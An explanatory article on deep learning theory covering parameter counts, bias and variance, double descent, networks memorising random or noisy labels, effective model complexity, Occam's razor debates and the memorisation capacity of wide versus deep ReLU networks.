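# Parameter count, depth and the feature-to-sample ratio: what determines a model's expressivity and its error on new kinds of data

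## The quantities involved and how test error is measured

In supervised machine learning, a program adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula reproduces a set of worked examples, and people then apply the formula to new cases. The formula is the model, the adjustable numbers are its parameters, and the adjusting is training. Each example, or sample, pairs an input with its correct output, called a label, such as a photograph with the word "dog" or a house's floor area with its price. The classical advice in statistics is to keep the number of parameters small relative to the number of examples, because a formula with enough parameters can match every example and still predict badly. Large neural networks often predict well despite going against this advice, though not on every kind of data. How well a model of a given size predicts depends on how its parameters are arranged, how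 many examples it is trained on, how training picks among the available formulas, and how closely the new cases resemble the training examples.

### A network small enough to count

A network with one hidden layer of three units might predict the price of a house from its floor area and age. Each hidden unit multiplies both inputs by its own weights, adds an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer multiplies the three results by three more weights and adds a final offset. The hidden layer therefore has 3 × (2 + 1) = 9 parameters and the output layer has 3 + 1 = 4, for a total of 13.

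Width is the number of units in a layer, here three. Depth is the number of layers applied in sequence, here two, counting the output layer. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of parameters in a network of this shape as (d + 1)W + (W + 1)K, where d is the number of inputs, W the width and K the number of outputs. Doubling the width to six brings the house-price network to 25 parameters. Keeping the width at three and inserting a second hidden layer adds 3 × (3 + 1) = 12 parameters, which also makes 25, but the two networks can compute different sets of functions.

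A feature is a number that the model computes from the input and then weights in its final sum. The outputs of the three hidden units are features, and ordinary training adjusts them along with the output layer. In a random-feature model, the hidden layer keeps its initial random weights and training fits only the output layer. The formula still contains 13 numbers, but only four of them are fitted parameters. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, base most of their survey on models of this simpler kind, in which a fixed map turns d input numbers into p features and training fits one weight for each feature. p can be much larger or smaller than d.

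| Symbol | Meaning | House-price network, ten houses |
|---|---|---|
| n | training samples | 10 |
| d | numbers in each input | 2 |
| p | fitted parameters or features | 13 (4 with the hidden layer fixed) |
| W | width | 3 |
| L | depth | 2 |
| γ | feature-to-sample ratio, p/n | 1.3 (0.4 with the hidden layer fixed) |

### What a model can represent, what training selects, how the result predicts

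*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes three things that discussions of model size often run together. Expressivity is the range of functions the model can represent for some setting of its parameters. A straight line cannot represent a parabola, however long anyone trains it. Selection is which of the functions in that range the training procedure returns. Proving that a good setting exists doesn't help if training never reaches it. Generalisation is the accuracy of the selected function on new data.

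An experiment with polynomials separates the three. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients to three regression problems, varying the number of training points and averaging over 100 fits. The penalty grew with the power of x, so the fit used high powers only where they were needed to match the data. The more familiar ridge penalty applies the same rate to every coefficient. The penalised model did as well as or better than both of the others at every data size and on every problem. The two 15th-order models have the same 16 coefficients and the same expressivity and differ only in selection, so the gap between them must come from selection. The penalised model would not do as well on every target, because a penalty on high powers assumes that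 the target depends mostly on low powers, and some targets do not.

### Errors on familiar and on shifted data

Training error is the average error over the n training samples. For numerical labels, the error is usually the squared difference between prediction and label; for a classifier, it is the share of samples the classifier gets wrong. Test error is the expected error on a fresh sample, which people estimate from examples kept out of training. It is called in-distribution error if the fresh samples come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution error if they come from a different source.

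The difference can be large. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets in which the training and test sources differ in ways that occur in practice. Their standard model for spotting tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on new slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% of the time on slides from another hospital. (Repeated training runs scattered widely, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points.)

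Koh and colleagues explain that this comparison has a weakness, because the new hospital's slides might simply be harder. Isolating the effect of the shift requires holding the test data fixed and changing the training data. They did this for a task of finding wheat heads in field photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder for any model to detect. A model whose training data included some of the North American images scored 63.3% on the rest, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without them. Both models were tested on the same images, so harder photographs cannot explain the gap.

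Data can change in several ways, and models respond to them differently.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where a drawing of a cat is still labeled "cat".

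The proportions of groups within the data can also change. A model may do well on average because it does well on the largest group, so researchers report the worst-group error, the highest error rate among defined subgroups. In the WILDS data on toxic online comments, where the groups are comments that mention particular demographics, the average error was 7.8% and the worst-group error was 44.0%. Spurious features often cause such gaps. These are features, such as the background of a photograph, that correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it.

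Noisy inputs, such as grainy photographs, contain random measurement error. The noise may affect the training data, the test data or both. Unlike pure covariate shift, it can also change the best prediction rule, because the same recorded value can come from a range of true values.

Noisy labels are wrong or imprecise answers attached to correct inputs. The standard way to describe them in regression is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true rule and ε is a random error with mean zero. A model that reaches zero training error on such data has reproduced the errors along with the rule.

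### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The classical account of model size starts from a thought experiment. Suppose someone could collect the training set again and again, train a fresh model each time, and record its prediction for one particular house. Bias is the distance between the average of those predictions and the truth. Variance is the spread of the predictions around their own average. For squared error, the expected test error splits exactly:

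expected test error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

The last term is the randomness in the labels, which no model can predict. The other two, squared bias and variance, can trade off, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true value is 3. A rigid model, retrained on four data sets, predicts 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.1. Its average is 2, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0.01. A flexible model predicts 1, 5, 2 and 4. Its average is 3, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 2.5. Leaving out label noise, the rigid model has an expected error of 1.01 and the flexible model 2.5, even though the rigid model's predictions are always too low.

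Adding parameters to a small model usually lowers its bias, because the model can come closer to the true rule, and raises its variance, because the model fits the random variation in its particular sample more closely. At first bias falls more than variance rises, but later the rise in variance is larger. Test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the number of parameters grows, and the traditional advice is to use the number at the bottom of the U.

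The U-shaped curve describes under-parameterised models, which are too small to fit every training example exactly. The interpolation threshold is the size at which training error first reaches zero, and models beyond it are over-parameterised. Belkin and colleagues found that test error often peaks near the threshold and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern they named double descent. At the threshold the model has barely enough capacity to fit the data, so small errors in the labels can greatly change the whole function. Larger models can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training may select a smoother fit. The standard example is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares. Dar and colleagues note that in linear models, gradient descent started at zero finds this solution without explicit regularisation. Benign overfitting occurs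 when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its test error barely increases. The decomposition into bias and variance still holds in all these cases. According to Zhao, variance need not keep rising with size, and larger models need not always do better.

Double descent is also not universal. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the pattern appears when complexity is measured by parameter count, which may be a poor measure for non-linear models, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Part of the reason may be that language models are often trained on each text only once or a few times and never come near zero training error, which is why Dar and colleagues do not count their pretraining as a standard over-parameterised case. An alternative to parameter count is the effective number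 of parameters, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to the training labels.

### Ten points and a polynomial

Whether a model is over-parameterised depends on the data set as well as the model. Suppose a polynomial of degree k is fitted to ten points with different x-values. It has one input number (d = 1) and p = k + 1 features, each with its own coefficient, because every power of x counts as a feature, including the constant. A cubic has p = 4, so the feature-to-sample ratio γ is 0.4, and it will generally miss some of the points. At degree 9, p = 10 and γ = 1, and exactly one polynomial passes through all ten. At degree 30, p = 31 and γ = 3.1. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, explains that there are infinitely many exact fits once parameters outnumber points. With 1,000 points instead of ten, the same degree-30 polynomial has γ = 0.031 and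 is under-parameterised.

The same holds for networks. Belkin and colleagues expect a network to need roughly one parameter per training example per output before it can fit its data exactly. In their test on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, the threshold was indeed about 40,000 parameters, which for 784-pixel images means a hidden layer of about 50 units. ImageNet has about a million photographs in a thousand classes, so by this rule it would require a billion parameters. Many networks trained on ImageNet have fewer than that, though they would be heavily over-parameterised on a small data set. The rule is rough because it assumes that all thousand outputs must match their target numbers, and a network that only has to rank the right class first may need fewer parameters.

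Past the threshold, we can learn little from parameter count without knowing which exact fit training selects. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random ReLU features and again with 4,000, taking the minimum-norm solution each time. Both curves pass through every point, but the one with 4,000 features looks smoother, and the norm of its coefficients, suitably scaled, is about 159, compared with about 695 for the other. With more features, there are more exact fits to choose from, including some with smaller coefficients.

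Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, traced the whole pattern with 20 noisy points from a sine curve. They again took the minimum-norm fit, but used Legendre polynomials, which are numerically better behaved than plain powers of x. Degree 1 was too rigid to follow the curve, degree 5 fitted well, degree 20 swung wildly between the points, and degree 50 did better than degree 20. A degree-19 polynomial already has 20 coefficients, one for each point, so the threshold is one degree lower than they place it. They conclude that one can over-parameterise instead of searching for the right degree and still get a good model. This goes further than the comparison they describe, which is between degree 50 and the peak, not between degree 50 and degree 5.

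How low the error gets at the far end of the curve depends on the building blocks and on how "smallest" is defined. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, start from a classical failure that occurs even without noise. When the unique lowest-degree polynomial is fitted through equally spaced points on the smooth curve 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, its worst error grows without limit as points are added. They then hold the points fixed and raise the degree far beyond the number of points. With Chebyshev polynomials, another standard set of building blocks, and the smallest sum of squared coefficients, the fitted curve still passes through every point but shrinks towards zero nearly everywhere else. Its error falls from the peak but settles at a level that a constant prediction would usually beat. With plain powers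 of x and the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, the curve instead stays close to the target between the points, provided that the target's own power series has no negative coefficients.

Rescaling the Chebyshev polynomials so that high degrees are penalised more heavily, much as Wilson's penalty does, produces a proper double descent on a similar curve. For the Legendre polynomials that Polson and Sokolov used, Wein and Wojtowytsch find that the fit behaves well at large finite degrees, but they conjecture that it also eventually collapses towards zero, only more slowly.

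## Image networks trained on wrong labels

Past the interpolation threshold, a polynomial's error depended on which exact fit the training procedure selected. The same problem arises on a larger scale with image networks, whose exact fits are too complicated to plot and inspect. Some of the most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately put wrong labels in the training data. Because they know which labels are wrong, they can measure whether a network reproduces them and how that affects its error on new images.

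### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in a thousand classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, and small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. These networks had 24 to 35 parameters per training image, more than the ten per image (one for each class) that Belkin and colleagues expect an exact fit to need.

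They then replaced every training label with a random class and retrained the same networks with the same settings. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly when trained without regularisation.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
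| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

All four networks reproduced nearly every random label, but on test images they did no better than guessing among ten classes. Theorems on memorisation guarantee that such fits exist for networks of this size. Surprisingly, ordinary gradient descent found them, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. On ImageNet, a full-size Inception network matched 95.20% of more than a million random labels and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks also fit images of pure random noise, and did so faster than they fit random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from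 one another than photographs of the same class do.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, giving each image a fixed chance of receiving a random class. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. Test error rose steadily with the corruption and reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only as the labels became entirely random. At intermediate levels, the networks could still learn from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

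Memorising random labels also leaves some information about the images in the weights. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 different ones. In some set-ups, the second round was faster than training from scratch, even after they rescaled the weights to their original size. They traced part of this benefit to the first layer, whose weights come to vary along the same main directions as the image data. With a different initial scale and number of random classes, the second round was slower. In both cases, the final accuracy on true labels was lower than with training from scratch.

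Zhang and colleagues then tested whether regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, explains the good results on true labels. They trained networks with and without three of these techniques: weight decay, a ridge penalty on the network's weights; data augmentation, which adds cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images; and dropout, which disables random units during training.

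Small Inception scored 89.05% on CIFAR-10 with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has more parameters but scored 33 points lower, so the arrangement of the parameters made about ten times as much difference as the regularisers. Regularisers had a larger effect on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% without them, and augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. They did not reliably prevent memorisation, since the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay on. Small AlexNet, however, could not fit random labels with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The CIFAR-10 results support "not necessary", but whether the ImageNet results do depends on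 whether 59.80% counts as good, since it is far above chance but 18 points below the same network's accuracy with regularisers.

### What the experiment rules out

Classical learning theory tries to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and test error, by measuring how rich a class of functions the model can represent. The random labels defeat any such bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of samples:

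1. A bound of this kind has the same value whatever the labels are.
2. On random labels, small Inception had a gap of about 90 percentage points.
3. A valid bound for this network and 50,000 images must therefore allow a gap of at least 90 points.
4. On true labels, the same network had a gap of about 14 points.
5. The bound is equally compatible with a network that has learned nothing, so it cannot explain the 14 points.

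Two standard measures of richness, Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension and Rademacher complexity, fail in this way. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best function in the class can match random labels, which is nearly what the experiment tested. For these networks, it is close to its maximum of 1.

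The classical account cannot be defended by assuming that training reaches only a small, simple part of what an architecture can represent. The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If the class of functions that training can reach were simple, the network could not have fitted the random labels, and its training error would have been high as well as its test error. The same training procedure fitted those labels almost perfectly, so the reachable class is rich too. Uniform stability, a measure of how much replacing one example can change the trained model, does not rescue the account either, because it is a worst-case property of the training algorithm and ignores the labels.

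The argument does not apply to bounds that depend on the labels or the trained weights, because those bounds can differ between the two runs. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention margin bounds, which depend on how decisively the trained model separates the classes.

They also give an argument that applies when most labels are right. If 15% of labels are unpredictable in both the training and test data, no model can have a test error below 15%. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least 15 points between its training and test error, however many samples it was trained on, so no theorem can guarantee that the gap will shrink to zero with more data.

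### Peaks in width, training time and sample size

The four CIFAR-10 networks were all well past the threshold. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) studied what happens as networks approach it. Their main example is ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block. The standard version has 64 filters in its first group of layers and 128, 256 and 512 in the later groups. They scaled all four numbers together, changing the width W but not the depth L. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with augmentation. Before training, they gave each label a 15% chance of being replaced by a random wrong class, and they kept these errors fixed during training.

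As the networks became wider, test error fell, rose to a peak at the width where they could just fit the training set, and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues found similar peaks with other convolutional networks and optimisers, and with transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that translated German into English and English into French.

Test error can also peak while a single network trains. With 20% wrong labels, the test error of a wide ResNet18 fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose in the classical U shape, so it was best to stop training early. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the data, and more training only improved them. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the test error was lower at the end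 than at its first minimum, so stopping when it began to rise would have produced a worse network.

Most surprisingly, adding training data does not always reduce error. More samples lower the curve of error against model size, but they also move its peak toward larger models, because fitting a larger training set requires a larger model. For some model sizes, the second effect cancels the first. With the five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four times as many images brought no improvement over a range of widths. The translation models of some sizes did worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because they were past the peak for the smaller set but at the peak for the larger one.

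### Effective model complexity

To describe all three peaks at once, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with a quantity that they call effective model complexity. It belongs to a training procedure, which includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. It is the largest number of samples that the procedure can fit to near-zero training error, on average over samples from a given source:

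effective model complexity = max { n : average training error on n samples ≤ ε }

For example, a hypothetical procedure that runs for 50 epochs might fit at most 20,000 noisy images. On a training set of 50,000, it is under-parameterised, whatever its parameter count. Running it for 500 epochs might raise its effective complexity to 50,000 and put it on the peak, and running it longer could take it past the peak. Widening the network also raises the effective complexity, while adding wrong labels lowers it because they are harder to fit. Effective complexity can therefore explain why the peak moves when the labels get noisier and why it appears during training, which the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot. In a random-feature model, the effective complexity is the number of features.

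"Deep Double Descent" hypothesizes that when a model's effective complexity is well below or well above n, the number of training samples, any change that raises it lowers test error, and that when it is close to n, such a change may lower or raise test error. The researchers acknowledge that this is informal. They have no principle for choosing ε, the training error threshold used to define effective complexity, and used 0.1. They do not specify how far below or above n is far enough, and the width of the critical region around n depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand.

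The choice of ε affects whether a network must memorise wrong labels to reach the cut-off. With 15% wrong labels, a network that fits every correct label and no wrong one has a training error of 15%, so it has to memorise some wrong labels to get below 10%. In the experiments with 5% wrong labels, a network can pass the cut-off without memorising any. The hypothesis is also hard to refute near the threshold, where it allows either outcome, and nobody can compute the effective complexity of a deep network without training it. The hypothesis predicts roughly where the test error will peak, but not how high the peak will be.

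### How wrong labels sharpen the peak

On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the test error of Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNet18s had a plateau near the threshold but no peak. Adding wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak, and adding more made the peak higher and moved it to larger networks. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) describes the same trend in five-layer convolutional networks with 0%, 10% and 20% wrong labels. It also reports a peak at 0%, and suggests that CIFAR-10 already contains labelling errors. For networks of this type at 0%, Nakkiran and colleagues had found a peak with the Adam optimiser but not with stochastic gradient descent.

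Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak much as in the polynomial case. A network at the threshold has effectively one exact fit, which wrong labels distort, while a larger network has many. They also trained five networks, each with its own random draw of 15% wrong labels, and took a majority vote. Voting helped most near the threshold. This supports their explanation, because averaging reduces variance and so should help most where variance causes most of the errors.

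The peak in test error can also appear without wrong labels. ResNet18s had one when trained on the original labels of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and the translation models had one too. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as one way of making the data harder for the model to match, and expect any large enough mismatch to produce a peak.

A small amount of label noise may be enough to cause the peak in test error during training. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports tests of ResNet18s with up to 10% wrong labels. Networks of standard width or wider showed a strong second descent once more than 2.5% of the labels were wrong, while narrow networks showed little or none at any noise level. In another test, with 20% wrong labels, double descent disappeared when the images were reduced to their 100 directions of greatest variation or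 fewer. Fine detail in the images therefore seems to be part of the cause.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) tracked separately how well networks fitted correct and wrong labels. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The networks had two, four and six hidden layers and roughly 4, 9 and 14 million parameters. The largest learned only the correct labels for its first 100 epochs. From then until about epoch 7,000 it learned the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. After that, its test loss fell again while it still fitted the wrong labels well, and in that sense the overfitting was benign.

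The other two networks also learned the correct labels first and eventually fitted the wrong ones about as well, but neither had a second descent in a million epochs. All three were far over-parameterised by raw parameter count, so neither that count nor the quality of the fit distinguishes the network that recovered.

Kubo and colleagues propose that the largest network separated correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones internally. For each class, such as frogs, they compared its average internal response to correctly labelled examples with its average response to mislabelled ones. The responses grew less alike during training, most of all in the layers near the output. They suggest that a small part of the network handles the general pattern and the rest stores the exceptions. The network with four hidden layers separated the examples about as well but did not recover, so separation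 alone cannot explain recovery. They also found a single unit in an early layer whose response grew very large around the time of the second descent. Similar units appeared in the smaller networks, but much later and without any recovery. Nobody removed the unit to test whether the second descent depends on it, and the three networks differ in width as well as depth, so the proposal is plausible but rests on one successful run.

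### Early stopping, penalties and the phase transition

Most of these peaks disappear if training stops at the best moment, because a procedure that stops before it has fitted the data keeps its effective complexity below the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception in ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, where test error still peaked as width increased, even with the best stopping time. They saw no case in which more data hurt under optimal early stopping, though they knew of no reason why it couldn't happen.

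Regularisation does not always remove the peak. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same research, restricts the finding to networks without early stopping or regularisation, but the paper includes convolutional networks that had peaks despite a small fixed weight decay. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in a ResNet18 with 20% wrong labels, the error curve resembled the one for width, because weaker decay raises effective complexity. A penalty poorly matched to the amount of data and noise can therefore put a network at the peak.

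Linear regression allows exact calculations of these effects. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, treat the threshold as a phase transition, like the freezing of water, where a small change in one quantity changes the behaviour of the whole system. Here the quantity is the feature-to-sample ratio γ. They let n and p grow together and train by gradient descent without a penalty. If D is the variance of the label noise, r the mean square of the true weights and s the variance of the starting weights, the test error settles at

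- D / (1 − γ) for γ below 1
- (r + s)(γ − 1)/γ + Dγ/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

Both expressions grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Below this threshold, training eventually erases the effect of the starting weights. Above it, n samples constrain only n of the p directions in which the weights can move, and gradient descent does not change the rest, so large starting weights do lasting harm. The share of directions that keep their starting values is (p − n)/p, or (γ − 1)/γ. Li and Goldenfeld compare this persistence with the current in a superconductor, which continues after the voltage is removed.

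Early stopping works in this model because the error peak becomes high only after long training. The number of steps that training needs to settle grows as 1/(1 − γ)² near the threshold. At γ = 1, training never settles, and the error grows as the square root of training time.

A ridge penalty has a similar effect. For weak penalties, the peak's height is inversely proportional to the square root of the penalty, so a penalty four times as strong halves the height. With D = r = 1 and starting weights of zero, the error without a penalty is 2 at γ = 0.5, infinite at γ = 1 and 2.5 at γ = 2. With a penalty of strength 1, the paper's equations for training on all samples at every step give about 1.41, 1.62 and 1.78. The peak is gone, and the error rises slowly with γ because the same number of samples has to determine more weights.

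The model does not explain well why large networks perform well. In the same example, always predicting zero gives an error of 2, and without a penalty, the error in the second descent approaches 2 but stays above it. Li and Goldenfeld think the transition is probably universal across architectures, but they have derived it only for linear regression, and studies of how language models improve with size generally find no peak. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) similarly limit the exact theory of the peak to linear regression, random-feature models and kernel methods. They regard the phase transition as a useful analogy for deep non-linear networks, but one without a complete theory.

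### Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a network with over a million parameters can memorise wrong labels and still predict well without contradicting the classical theory behind this advice. They also argue that the usual way of resolving the apparent conflict has a gap.

In the classical theory, a class of models is simple if it has a low capacity to fit arbitrary labels. A theorem shows that training error is a reliable guide to test error, for every possible source of data, exactly when this capacity is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower. The practical advice is to use a simple class or to give up some fit in exchange for simplicity. Neither the theorem nor the advice assumes that the world is simple. The networks of Zhang and colleagues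 don't follow the advice in either form, yet they generalise. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its guarantee covers even the worst possible data, and lacking that guarantee doesn't mean a network will fail.

The newer explanation is that training selects a simple model from the many that fit the training data exactly. Wilson's preference for simple solutions is one version of this idea, which Mikhail Belkin has called "a very pure form of Occam's razor". "Simple" may mean a small norm, a smooth curve or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that simplicity is here a property of individual models rather than of the whole class, and they know of no comparable theorem that connects this property to good prediction. Simple models can also form a class with high capacity. The curves sin(ax), for example, have a single adjustable number a, yet the class has infinite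 VC dimension. Conversely, a class of just a few very complicated functions has low capacity.

A model's measured simplicity also depends on the features used to represent the data. Zhang and colleagues found an example with handwritten digits. The minimum-norm exact fit to the raw images had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Either the better model was less simple by this measure, or the two norms are not comparable. If they are not comparable, someone still has to explain why one set of features is the right one for measuring simplicity.

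There must therefore be some reason why models that are simple in a given description tend to be good. One proposal is that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find this assumption too strong to accept in general. It would also be circular to use the success of machine learning as evidence for the assumption and then use the assumption to explain that success. They are more sympathetic to the idea that people collect and classify data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, and to explanations limited to one domain, such as the statistical regularities of natural images. They cite work in which the bias of standard ReLU networks toward simplicity suits image classification but not tabular data.

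Compression bounds seem to supply the missing theorem. If a trained network has a short description in a code fixed in advance, its test error is provably close to its training error, and for some large networks these bounds are tight enough to be informative. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is again an assumption about the data. This reply is only partly convincing, because a trained network's compressibility can be measured rather than assumed. But measuring it doesn't explain why training on real photographs should produce compressible networks.

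They describe the move to explanations for particular domains as something of a retreat. The results with random labels suggest that the move was unavoidable. When training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the test error, which was 90% on random labels. An explanation of why the same network performs well on true labels has to include some fact about those labels.

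## Memorising a dataset with wide and with deep networks

The CIFAR-10 networks that reproduced random labels had far more parameters than memorising requires. A ReLU network can memorise n distinct inputs with arbitrary labels if some setting of its weights reproduces every label. This depends only on expressivity, because training doesn't have to find that setting. The minimum network size depends on the width and depth, and on how many digits each weight may have.

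### One wide layer

Zhang and colleagues proved that one hidden layer and 2n + d weights are enough for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction has three steps:

1. Choose a direction along which no two inputs coincide, and replace each input with its position on that line. This takes d weights.
2. Give the hidden layer n units, each with a threshold below which it outputs zero and above which its output rises at slope one. Place one threshold just before each point. This takes n numbers.
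3. Set the n output weights from left to right. The first point activates only the first unit, so its label fixes the first weight. The second point activates two units, one of which already has its weight, so its label fixes the second weight, and so on.

For example, suppose three training points at 1, 2 and 3 have labels 1, 0 and 1, and the units have thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first unit outputs 0.5 at the first point, so its output weight must be 2. At the second point, the first two units output 1.5 and 0.5, so the second weight w must satisfy 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w = 0, which gives w = −6. The third weight is 10. The network now matches all three labels, but it outputs −2 at 2.5, between two training points. With thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 instead, the output weights are 1, −2 and 2, and the network still matches all three labels but outputs 0.5 at 2.5.

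For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the formula gives 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in their small Inception network. (The formula counts the shared direction once. A standard fully connected layer would repeat its d weights in every unit.)

They also describe a deeper version that cuts the line into k intervals and handles one interval per layer. The extra depth reduces the width to order n/k, but the number of weights is still of order n.

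If the labels can be any real numbers, no network does much better. Yang and Yang (2026) explain why in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. The n outputs are piecewise polynomial functions of the p weights, and such functions cannot cover an n-dimensional set of possible labels if p is less than n. This limit does not apply to labels from a finite list, such as ten classes.

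### Fewer weights in deeper networks

For finite lists, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, constructed a network only 12 units wide and about √n layers deep. Its number of weights also grows as √n, apart from logarithmic factors. It works like a lookup table:

- The first layers place the inputs on a line and stretch it until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart, so that no two share the same whole-number part.
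- The next layers find which of about √n blocks the point belongs to. Each block has two very long whole numbers, built into the weights. One strings together the positions of the block's points in binary, and the other strings together their labels.
- The remaining layers read both numbers a few digits at a time, compare each position with the input, and output the label that goes with the match.

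Reading the digits requires depth. Doubling the binary fraction 0.1011 moves its first digit in front of the point, giving 1.011. A few layers can remove that digit and pass the remainder, 0.011, to the next layers to read.

If the depth L has to be smaller than √n, Vardi and colleagues split the data into n/L² groups of L² points, build a narrow network for each group, and place these networks side by side. The total is then about n/L weights. The combined network is n/L² units wide, but most of its possible connections are absent. Yang and Yang read several stored entries in parallel and need a width of only about √n/L, with all connections present. Their result is

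W²L² ≈ n

which means that width times depth must be about √n. Since a fully connected network has about W²L weights, this again gives n/L.

The result assumes that the input dimension d is fixed and that the number of possible labels, C, grows no faster than a power of n. The inputs must also lie in a ball of radius 1 with every pair at least δ apart, where 1/δ grows no faster than a power of n. Closer points require more digits to tell apart. If δ shrinks exponentially with n, the saving disappears, and W²L must again be of order n.

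For a million points, √n is 1,000. The table omits constants and logarithms except in the first row, which gives the two-layer construction for comparison. The last column applies to labels with two possible values.

| Width W | Depth L | Weights | Bits per weight, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 + d | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

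The omitted constants are large. For a million evenly spaced points on a line with two labels, Yang and Yang's explicit formulas give a network 22 units wide with 24,553 hidden layers. If fully connected, it has about 12.4 million weights, six times as many as the two-layer construction. For a billion points, the same formulas give about 470 million weights, compared with two billion for the two-layer construction. The deep network therefore saves weights only on very large data sets.

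### The labels still take up n bits

The last column of the table follows from a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ ways to give n points one of two labels each. A network with p weights of B bits each has at most 2^(pB) settings, and each setting produces one labelling, so pB must be at least n for the network to produce every labelling. Memorising a million arbitrary yes-or-no labels therefore takes at least a million bits in total, which is 10 bits per weight with 100,000 weights and 1,000 bits per weight with 1,000 weights.

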